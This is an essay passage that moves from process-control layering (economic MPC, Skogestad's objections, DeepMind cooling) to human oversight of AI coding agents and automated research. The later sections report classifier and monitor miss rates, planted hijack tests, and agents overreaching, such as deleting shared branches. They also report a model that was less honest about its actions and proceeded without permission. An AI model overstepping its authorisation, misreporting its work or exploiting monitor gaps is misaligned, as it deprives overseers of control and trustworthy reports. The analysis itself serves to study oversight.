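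Control theorists call this property dissipativity. *Dissipativity in economic model predictive control* (2019) reports that the converse also holds if the inputs can steer the plant well enough, so such a function exists whenever steady operation is best. When steady operation is best, economic MPC has no long-run advantage over a layered design that reaches the right steady state. It can do better only while the plant is moving to that state, after a disturbance or a change in prices. This doesn't apply to the cold store with alternating prices, because its best operation is never steady.

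### What a simulated energy system gained

In *Economic model predictive control of integrated energy systems*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2022) tested a simulated plant that often changes its operating point. The plant supplies one building with electricity and cooling from solar panels, a gas microturbine, a fuel cell, a battery, two chillers and a tank of cold water. It has no grid connection, so its generators have to follow demand closely.

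The layered version had an hourly plan, an optimizer that set steady-state targets every two minutes, and a tracking MPC that acted every five seconds. Wu and colleagues compared it with their economic version over 24 hours in three kinds of conditions. Their overall index adds the errors in meeting electricity demand, the errors in building temperature, and the fuel used.

| Conditions | Index improved by, temperature free within 0.5 °C | Index improved by, exact temperature | Fuel saved, temperature free within 0.5 °C | Fuel saved, exact temperature |
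|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 32.9% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| Rapid changes in weather and demand | 16.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Little sun | 18.2% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

The layered version always had to aim for the exact temperature. When the economic version had to do the same, most of its advantage disappeared. People barely notice half a degree, so letting the temperature drift is a sensible way to save fuel. A layered design could do that too, but Wu and colleagues didn't test one that did. The large percentages also depend on an index that adds together electrical errors, degrees and fuel, and would change if these were weighted differently. The fuel savings, which are easier to interpret, are small.

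The economic version only partly merges optimization and control. It still has four controllers, which act every hour, every two minutes, every eight seconds and every two seconds, and the slower ones still send reference values to the faster ones. But each controller also includes fuel use in its own objective, so it can optimize fuel use while the plant is moving between operating points. Wu and colleagues rejected a single controller because it would need too much computation and because a model that mixes very fast and very slow processes is numerically unreliable.

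The economic version, divided in this way, needed 997 seconds of computing per simulated hour on an ordinary laptop processor. The layered version needed 2,983 seconds because its tracking MPC used a single model of the whole system, and solving it took almost four-fifths of that time. Splitting the problem by speed saved far more computing time than including the economics added.

### Skogestad's objections

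In his lecture slides *Plantwide process control*, Skogestad asks whether to combine the layers and answers, "NO, combining layers is generally not a good idea!" He accepts that a single layer is optimal in theory, and his objections concern what it takes to build and maintain one.

The combined controller needs a detailed dynamic model of everything it controls, while separate layers can each use a different, much simpler model. The optimizer typically uses a physical model of the steady state, and the MPC uses a linear model fitted to experiments on the plant. Engineers can tune a local controller on the running equipment with hardly any model. Most chemical plants are one of a kind, so a company can't spread the cost of a detailed model over many sites. A new plant also needs working controls on its first day, before anyone has the data to fit such a model.

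A separate control layer can reduce the modelling that engineers need to do. To control the level in a tank, for example, they can install a flow meter on the outlet and let a fast local controller adjust the valve until the flow reaches its target. A slower controller sets that target based on the tank's level. Nobody needs to know how the flow depends on the valve's position. A model predictive controller (MPC) that moves the valve directly needs a model of the valve, and engineers have to tune the controller so that it doesn't rely too heavily on that model.

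Tuning is difficult for a related reason: the combined objective adds running costs in dollars to a penalty on abrupt moves, so someone has to decide how many dollars smoother valve movement is worth. Skogestad adds that it is hard to put a price on stability margins, meaning how wrong the model can be before the plant starts to oscillate. In a layered design, the engineer can make one loop fast and another slow and see the effect of each setting, whereas a single weight in a combined design can affect many responses at once. This is also why he calls economic MPC slow, since it is hard to speed up only the part of the plant that needs it.

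Another concern is robustness. A predictive controller relies more on its model, and less on feedback from the plant, than simple controllers do. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that an earlier form of optimal control, closely related to MPC, has no guaranteed stability margins, so in extreme cases even a tiny modelling error can destabilise it. Skogestad acknowledges that well-tuned MPC usually copes well in practice. But he worries more broadly that a highly optimized system handles the problems its designers expected and fails badly on others. He describes the case for this view as more philosophical than mathematical.

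His last objection is that the system takes time and money to install and maintain. Any change to the equipment can make part of the model wrong, and someone has to notice and correct the error.

Skogestad has some experimental support. In 1996 N. Lawrence Ricker compared simple local controllers with nonlinear model predictive control (MPC) on the Tennessee Eastman problem, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a standard test. The local controllers did better, even at handling limits, which is supposed to be MPC's strength. But this was one benchmark, thirty years ago, and the MPC tracked targets rather than optimizing profit directly. Skogestad prefers MPC where many parts of a plant strongly affect each other, or where the controller can use advance information about prices or demand.

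### Optimizing in advance

Skogestad instead proposes doing most of the optimization before the plant runs, by choosing the right variables for the controllers to hold constant. He gives the example of a marathon runner who wants to finish as fast as possible. A constant heart rate is a better target than a constant speed, because the best speed changes with the slope while the best heart rate changes little.

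A combination of measurements can be better still. In his example, each degree of slope raises the best heart rate by 0.25 beats a minute and lowers the best speed by 0.2 metres a second. A runner who keeps

heart rate + 1.25 × speed

constant is therefore at the optimum on any slope, since 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.2 = 0. No one has to solve an optimization problem during the race.

When the best operating point lies at a limit, the controller only has to keep the plant close to that limit. Suppose a distillation column separates methanol from water, and customers accept up to 1% water in the methanol. Water is cheaper than methanol, so the owner wants the water content as close to 1% as possible. If it swings by 0.3 percentage points around the target, the target can be no higher than 0.7%. If better control reduces the swings to 0.1 points, engineers can raise the target to 0.9%. The merged grid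 controller required a similar safety margin, and in both cases the most profitable target depends on how well the fast layer works.

All this works best when the layers differ enough in speed. Skogestad recommends that the lower layer be at least four times as fast as the upper one, and preferably ten times. The minimum comes from two simple control loops with time constants τ1 (slow) and τ2 (fast), whose combined behaviour follows

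τ1·τ2·s² + τ1·s + 1 = 0

This equation has no oscillating solution as long as τ1 ≥ 4·τ2. An hourly optimizer above a controller with a time constant of five minutes easily meets this condition, so merging them offers little benefit. Skogestad would consider economic MPC for small problems and where the two layers' speeds can't be kept apart. A batch process, for example, is never at steady state, so the optimizer may have to include the dynamics anyway.

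### When separate layers do just as well

Economic MPC was meant to optimize profit while the plant's state is changing, which the layered design could not do. *Economic Equivalence of Economic Model Predictive Control and Hierarchical Control Schemes* finds that a layered system can perform as well economically if engineers choose a different objective for its tracking layer.

A target can carry information about profit. Suppose the best reactor temperature is 80 °C, and running costs rise by $4 an hour when the temperature is one degree off and by $16 when it is two degrees off. The extra cost is then 4 × (temperature − 80)², which has the same form as the tracking objective with a weight of q = 4. If a pressure error of one bar costs $100 an hour, its weight should be 100. When the controller can't hold both, it will let the temperature deviate first, which is the more profitable choice,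 even though its formula contains no prices.

Zanon, Gros and Diehl (2016), in *A tracking MPC formulation that is locally equivalent to economic MPC*, turned this idea into a general procedure that also accounts for the plant's dynamics and limits. Near the best steady state, the difference between the tracking controller's input and that of economic MPC shrinks with the square of the distance from that state, so halving the distance cuts the difference to about a quarter. Engineers do the heavy calculation once, in advance, and the running controller needs no more computing power than an ordinary one.

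The procedure works only if economic MPC would itself bring the plant to the steady state. The approximation gets worse further from that state, and economic MPC typically performs better during large transitions. The weights also depend on prices, so a large price change can make them wrong.

*Bilevel MPC for Linear Systems* (2026) proves a stronger equivalence for plants with linear dynamics. When the upper layer accounts for how the lower one will respond to its targets, the two together choose exactly the same inputs as a single controller, from any starting point. That single controller generally amounts to economic MPC. A company could therefore keep the layers separate, and let people inspect the targets passed between them, without losing any profit. But the upper layer now needs a dynamic model of the plant, so Skogestad's first objection still applies.

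The result shows that the losses in existing layered systems come from the information the layers exchange, and that engineers can reduce those losses without merging the layers. Like Cai and colleagues' theorem about power grids, it doesn't show that these systems are optimal.

### What plants use

Many plants have fewer automatic layers than the standard diagram shows. Skogestad writes that industry usually has no separate optimization layer, so people choose the targets by hand or engineers build simple economic rules into the controls. According to *Decomposition and optimal operation* (2025), plants rarely use real-time optimization. MPC is established in refining and petrochemicals but is much less common elsewhere than people expected around 1990. Manual control is "still common", according to the same slide.

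Both methods have existed since the 1970s, but Skogestad says "the expected growth never came". New MPC installations in the process industries still mostly use linear models and algorithms that vendors developed in the 1980s and 1990s. Computers became much faster over those decades, so computing speed can't have been the main obstacle. These observations come from one expert, not a survey, and he favours the simpler methods. But researchers who want economic MPC to succeed describe similar obstacles.

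Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Economic data-enabled predictive control using machine learning*, blame the lack of accurate models and the need to measure a plant's entire internal state in real time. Their method learns from recorded inputs and outputs instead. A neural network converts the measurements into new variables in which the running cost has a simple quadratic form, so the controller can solve its optimization problem quickly. They tested it on a simulated chemical process. Skogestad considers machine learning unrealistic for process control because it needs a lot of data, which a new plant doesn't have.

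At least one working plant uses a learned controller. In early 2022, a system from the automation company Yokogawa ran part of a distillation process at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. Operators had been adjusting the valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't handle the task. The plant adopted the system permanently in 2023. The system automated a manual task and left the layers around it in place.

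Economic optimization has also spread to large heating and cooling systems, which can store energy and whose operators often pay electricity prices that change during the day. Stanford University's campus energy plant, for example, uses predictive software to schedule its equipment and its tanks of hot and cold water.

### Google's data centres

Google moved furthest from human approval in cooling its data centres. In July 2016 its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that neural networks had learned from past sensor readings how pumps, chillers and cooling towers affected energy use. The system recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. In a test at one data centre, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%, a saving equal to 15% of all the energy the site used beyond what its computers needed.

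Two years later the system controlled the cooling directly. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes how, every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of possible actions, and selected the combination that would use the least energy within its safety limits. Operators had asked for something like this because carrying out the earlier recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They had still learned from those recommendations, for instance that it was better to spread the cooling over more machines.

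DeepMind replaced the operators' approval with automatic checks. The system estimated its confidence in each action, discarded those with low confidence, and checked the rest against a list of limits that the operators had written. The data centre's local control system then checked the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, and the previous rule-based controls would take over. DeepMind also kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, although this reduced the savings.

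Energy savings grew from 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months, as the system gathered more data. These are the company's own figures, measured against the site's past performance. They aren't directly comparable with the 40% from 2016, which came from a test rather than months of continuous operation.

Trials in other companies' buildings produced smaller savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments at two sites with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment and building controls. The learned controller saved about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The main difficulties included learning from little past data and staying within the buildings' limits.

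Since then, direct control has become a commercial product. Jim Gao, who had led the work at DeepMind, co-founded Phaidra in 2019 to sell similar systems to data centres and factories. Meta reported in 2024 that a controller trained in a simulator had cut supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% at a pilot site.

### Why computing power was not enough

Google's system removed a person from between two layers but kept the layers separate. The learned system still sends instructions to a local control system, which can reject them. Speed did not force the change. PJM's dispatchers approve new targets every five minutes around the clock, and Google's system acts at the same interval, so a person could have approved each set of cooling instructions. The savings did not justify that work, and a mistake would affect only one building, where older controls could take over at once.

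In most chemical plants, the deciding factor was the cost of the model. A company would have to build and maintain it for a single site, while well-chosen targets already captured most of the profit. Refineries and petrochemical plants are large and their parts affect each other strongly, so MPC earned back its cost there, but companies kept it as a layer that follows targets. At the Japanese plant, the alternative to a learned controller was an operator working the valves, not a cheaper automatic controller. In Wu and colleagues' simulated building, a laptop could run the economic controller, but most of the benefit came from deciding that half a degree more or less did not matter for comfort.

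## AI agents: from approving each action to supervising many

Like Google's cooling system, coding agents have moved from proposing actions to taking them, but this shift involves far more people and is better recorded. An agent is a program in which an AI model works through a user's request one action at a time, such as searching files, running commands or editing code. Work with a coding agent has layers, as grid control does.

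| Layer | Rough interval | Decision | Who decided at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | seconds | which command to run or file to edit next | the model |
| Permission | seconds, before a risky step | whether the step may go ahead | the user |
| Review | hours to days | whether finished code joins the product | a colleague |
| Choice of tasks | days to weeks | what to work on | engineers, researchers and managers |
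| Deployment policy | weeks to months | which models to use or release, and under what limits | the company's leadership |

Waiting for approval delays an AI agent more than it delays a power grid. While a PJM dispatcher reviews a new solution, the plants keep following the last approved one, but an agent that has asked for permission stops working until someone answers. If it asks 60 times in a working day and the user takes two minutes to notice each prompt, it waits for two hours in total.

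### How users answered the prompts

Most data on this layer come from the companies that sell the agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required users' approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these approval prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company blames approval fatigue, in which people who face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day stop reading them. The acceptance rate alone can't prove this, because a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of prompts if one in a thousand were dangerous.

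Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, and users probably have opinions about them. Rejecting a plan may also just be a way to ask for a change, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance. But many users clearly no longer wanted to make the smaller decisions. By mid-2026, 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

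Users also move from approving each action to supervising many as they gain experience. jc-aiwiki, a personal website, summarises a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. About 20% of new users' sessions used automatic approval for every action, compared with over 40% among people who had used the tool at least 750 times. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the work that follows one message from the user.

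The two trends fit together because someone who sees every action in advance can decline a bad one, while someone who has switched off the prompts has to stop the agent. Part of the trend may reflect who keeps using the agent, since people who distrusted it probably stopped before using it 750 times.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed, while the longest turns grew quickly. The threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic noted that the rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were gradually giving the agent more freedom. A 45-minute turn exceeds Bainbridge's half-hour limit for close monitoring.

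The agent can also stop by itself. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog summary by ai-agent-economy, reports that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it. Like the alarms in the French power-network competition, these pauses help only if the agent recognises that it is in difficulty.

### A classifier in the user's place

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions. The company first offered this mode as an option. On 14 August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and on 22 October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

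The agent can read and search files, and edit files in the project's own folder, without going through the classifier. Shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere usually go to the classifier, which judges them in two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second reasons about whatever the first blocked and can allow it.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
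|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions in Anthropic employees' own sessions, and the second from 52 real cases in which the agent tried to go beyond what the user had authorised. The second stage therefore spares users about 810 needless blocks in 10,000 actions but lets through about five more of the 52 overreaching ones. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Someone at Anthropic had to decide how many interruptions to accept in order to catch one more overreaching action. That is a decision about rules, much like ERCOT's choice of how accurate a dispatch solution has to be.

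A person approving an action decides what they want, but a classifier has to infer it from what the person has written. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it started deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The engineers could not fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions without losing more than they gained.

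The classifier also works with less information than a user has. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools, leaving only the user's messages and the actions, so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision and malicious instructions hidden in a web page can't reach it directly. But if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

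To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

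Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier allowed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer who might lose a week's work could well read more carefully. Anthropic chose the test and had a product to promote. But when it introduced auto mode, it acknowledged that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. It still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

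The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found that 6.3% of the manually approved ones included a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their mode, perhaps according to the task, and an AI model graded the harm.

Outside firms have tested auto mode too, though Anthropic arranged the work and published the results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions, and none succeeded. This result mostly reflects the models' own resistance, since fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models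 even without the classifier.

People still write the rules. The classifier started with more than twenty kinds of action to block, and users can add others or specify which servers to trust. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking the user. People now decide the cases the automatic check could not settle, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

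Whether auto mode weakens or strengthens oversight depends on what the user did before. Users who read every prompt lose a chance to decide, while the quarter of sessions that used to run without prompts gain a check by the classifier. Careless users make different mistakes at different times, but a flaw in the classifier affects everyone who relies on it, just as one firmware update changed the response of the whole Hornsdale battery.

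### Review becomes the slow layer

Anthropic lets edits inside a project go ahead unchecked because people can review them later. This makes the review layer more important, and there is also more to review. Programmers usually submit code as a pull request, a set of changes that colleagues review before someone merges it into the product. Anthropic says that among its team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. At Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, agents work overnight and return finished pull requests for engineers to review in the morning.

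Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. If an agent cuts the writing to half an hour, the total falls from five hours to one and a half, and review's share of it rises from a fifth to two thirds. A faster agent could reduce the total further, but not below the hour spent on review.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic. The company itself was more cautious, saying that review would become the bottleneck if people could not keep up with Claude, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

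The most detailed independent evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

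The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. By April 2026 the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. But AI may not account for the whole increase. To remove changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues compared developers only with others at the company in the same month, and their main estimate of the effect was a 1.46-fold increase.

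The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The table applies the study's percentages to every 100 pull requests in early 2025, so its figures are approximate.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
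| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more code than before. The number of pull requests they commented on grew by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Much of the remaining growth was in pull requests approved without comment, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The company kept up by letting some work skip human review, and late in the study it began to let software approve some pull requests automatically.

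Common measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged dropped from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

It is much weaker evidence that AI review works as well as human review. The merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, so it can stay high while the code gets worse. Someone has to notice a fault before the code is reverted, and a fault in code for rare conditions can stay hidden for months, as the wrong setting at Hornsdale did. We would also expect flat rates if much of the earlier human review caught few faults. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how easily later developers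 could maintain the code, and they studied a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools.

The study shows that work piled up between the first human review and merging. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get through this stage than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They did not need more rounds of revision than the others, so the extra time does not seem to come from rework.

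By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from five coding agents merged faster on average than those written by people. It suggests this may be because the agents received narrower tasks. Pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than human ones. He and colleagues also found more comments on AI-written code, by about 9%.

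### The same attention, spread over more code

Public projects show a similar strain. Bodkin and colleagues examined the open-source code of 224 organisations involved in AI, covering 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those with such signs, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

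The depth of review changed more. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Over roughly the same period, the median regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. This suggests that reviewers write about as many comments as before, but spread them over far more code. That would match the company that He and colleagues studied, where the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month.

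Comments per line is an imperfect measure of how carefully people review code, because it falls when an AI model writes longer code for the same purpose, even if they are just as careful. Bodkin and colleagues also argue for a remedy of their own, but their data are public and do not come from a company that sells coding agents.

Human review was rarest for accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter, mostly with automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but less than 30% later. Among projects that were active throughout, the rate was about 40%.

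Reviewers can also approve code they do not understand. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that colleagues increasingly depend on the models to see what is going on. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. These experiments support Bainbridge's warning about fading skills.

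Bodkin and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles an oral exam. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research or software and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If the team failed, it would have to stop releasing anything that depended on the work until it could show that it understood the work. The auditors would need to examine only a random sample. If teams would fail on a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.75^17) of finding at least one failure. Nobody has tried this at a leading AI company, and the grading standards are untested.

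### Thirty thousand agents

At Anthropic, it is no longer practical for people to approve each action an AI agent takes. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any given time on the internal platform its staff used most, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. The company analysed more than a billion of these agents' decisions from that month. At five seconds each, approving them would have taken about 8,700 people working full time that month.

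An automatic monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. It blocked some 21,000 decisions in the month, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines records of the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases then go to people each week, roughly one for every 4.5 million decisions.

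These figures cover only what people see, so they don't show how much people miss. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor fails to detect problems, and 50 cases a week may reflect the available staff more than the number of serious incidents. To find out, someone, preferably from outside the company, would have to test the monitors with planted violations, as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

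### Who chooses the research

The layer above review is choosing what to work on, and nearly all the figures on it come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic rates its own research and development on a scale from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy), devised by the research institute Epoch AI. At level 3, Claude "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result.

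Claude led less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic has acknowledged that its own models did the rating, so the results depend on how those models interpret the records. They also depend on which tasks the company counted. The increase in Claude's share is probably too large to come from rating errors alone, but no outsider has confirmed the February or August figure.

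The definition of "leads" keeps a person in charge of approval but, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, does not require that person to understand what they approve. A researcher who reads every line and one who glances at a chart both count as supervising.

Other ways of measuring automation have problems too. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's earlier work on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. The same caution applies to the finding that no work has reached level 5.

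Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from this figure that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's overall effective output, if a line of code is still worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

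In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Agents also need help with longer tasks. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier identified these successes, and OpenAI counted only tasks with a clear outcome. An intervention could be correcting a serious error or just supplying a missing detail, so the figure shows that people remained involved but does not measure how much they understood.

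People also have less time for each agent. Before June, the total running time of agents in OpenAI's research organisation was below people's total working time. In mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Even a researcher who did nothing but watch would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of an agent's work.

OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. This fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, but share of text is a poor measure of influence. A recommendation to drop one experiment and expand another takes a few sentences, while the code for either can run to thousands of lines. An agent could therefore shape many research decisions while producing little planning text.

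OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. OpenAI now says that decisions about what to work on belong to people, but such a system would make some of them.

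## Will human oversight of AI follow the same path?

An automated researcher that chose its own questions would take over one of the last layers of work that people at AI companies still do. Whether companies allow this depends partly on competition, because a company that takes time to check its models' work may fall behind one that doesn't. The comparison with grids is of limited help here, since a grid operator usually has no rival in its own area.

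### The argument from competition

The argument that people will lose one layer after another has four premises:

1. A slow human layer costs money or performance.
2. Removing it brings a gain that managers see at once, while the harm it prevented is rare and hard to measure.
3. Companies that keep the layer lose customers, staff or investors to rivals that remove it.
4. Once a layer has gone, the next slowest one holds up the work, and the same pressure applies to it.

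If all four hold, people lose every layer in turn, even if nobody wanted that.

It is hard to dispute that human checks cost something, and code review did become the bottleneck once agents wrote most of the code. The claim that careful companies lose is less certain. A company gains from having a person check each action if

p · r · L > c

where p is the chance that an action is harmful, r is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, L is what one harmful action costs the company, and c is the cost of a check. Suppose a check takes two minutes of an engineer's time, or $2, and one action in 10,000 would do $50,000 of damage. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions saves $4.50 per check, so the company should keep the reviewer. One who catches 14%, about the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused planted commands, saves only $0.70.

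The result also depends on who bears the damage. If two thirds of it falls on outsiders who get no compensation, a good reviewer saves the company only $1.50 per check, which no longer covers the cost of the reviewer's time. Competition removes careless review first, but it can remove careful review too unless the law or customers make the company pay for the harm.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives the strongest form of the argument because it includes governments, which could write rules that bind every rival. It argues that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. A state that could raise its revenue from AI companies and run its offices with AI would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Economic power also influences politics and culture, so people who lose influence in one area find it harder to defend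 it in the others.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without a single transformative advance or AI systems hostile to people. They propose regulation, international coordination and basic research to prevent it. They describe a mechanism but don't measure how fast it works. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their account and a similar one, notes that both assume uninterrupted technological progress.

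### The case for slower change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, explained in a 2025 essay why they expect people to stay in control for much longer. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish a new method from the products that use it and from the spread of those products. For example, a language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Individuals may soon start making simple apps with the editor, but organisations take much longer to change how they work. A model's test results don't show whether a product built on it is useful, so models can improve quickly on tests while adoption remains slow.

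Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that careful companies lose to less careful ones. Customers don't want systems that do the wrong thing, so developers have a commercial reason to keep control of their systems. Waymo, for example, built a strong safety record, while less safe competitors such as Cruise and Uber gave up their self-driving car programmes.

Grids fit this account fairly well. Australia's long wait for five-minute settlement, for instance, was due more to rules, meters and money than to the speed of its dispatch computer.

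oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs up to 2035. But the essay, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong, disputes their reasoning. *AI is not normal technology* calls it a non sequitur to conclude from gradual effects that AI resembles earlier technologies. It nevertheless suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct, because a country that slowed its own defences would be exposed to adversaries who did not. Someone can thus think AI is exceptional and still oppose slowing it down.

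Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, points out that the argument that AI is a normal technology does not apply to laws against current harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

Slow adoption offers the least protection inside AI companies. A hospital has to buy a system, test it and retrain its staff, but a company that trains a model can use it to help develop the next one almost immediately. By Anthropic's own ratings, the share of its research that Claude leads has risen rapidly, which fits this pattern.

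### How far the grid supports a forecast

Texas's dispatch computer minimises a cost using a formula and limits that people wrote. An AI agent often gets a sentence or two and has to infer the rest of its goal. Grid operators who stop approving each target still control the result through the formula, but a user who stops approving an agent's actions also leaves part of the goal to the agent, and so gives up more control. Vague goals also give companies a reason to keep people involved, because customers notice when an agent has misunderstood them. Oversight is therefore more valuable when the goal isn't fully written down, but that doesn't settle whether it will survive.

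Grid engineers can also use physics to calculate how fast frequency will fall after a failure, and so how quickly protection has to act. Nobody has a similar equation for an AI agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that should issue an alert within 30 minutes of surfacing worrying activity. If the alert is among the most serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 more actions in that hour. Whether this is too many depends on what the agent can reach, which is hard to know in an open setting. Rules written in advance are therefore a weaker substitute for supervision with agents than they are on a grid.

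Grid equipment also changes less than AI models do. A battery must pass tests before its owner can sell fast frequency response, and its response curve should then stay the same until someone changes the settings. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new model can behave worse than the old one. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September not to release. In tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and tended to go ahead without asking permission.

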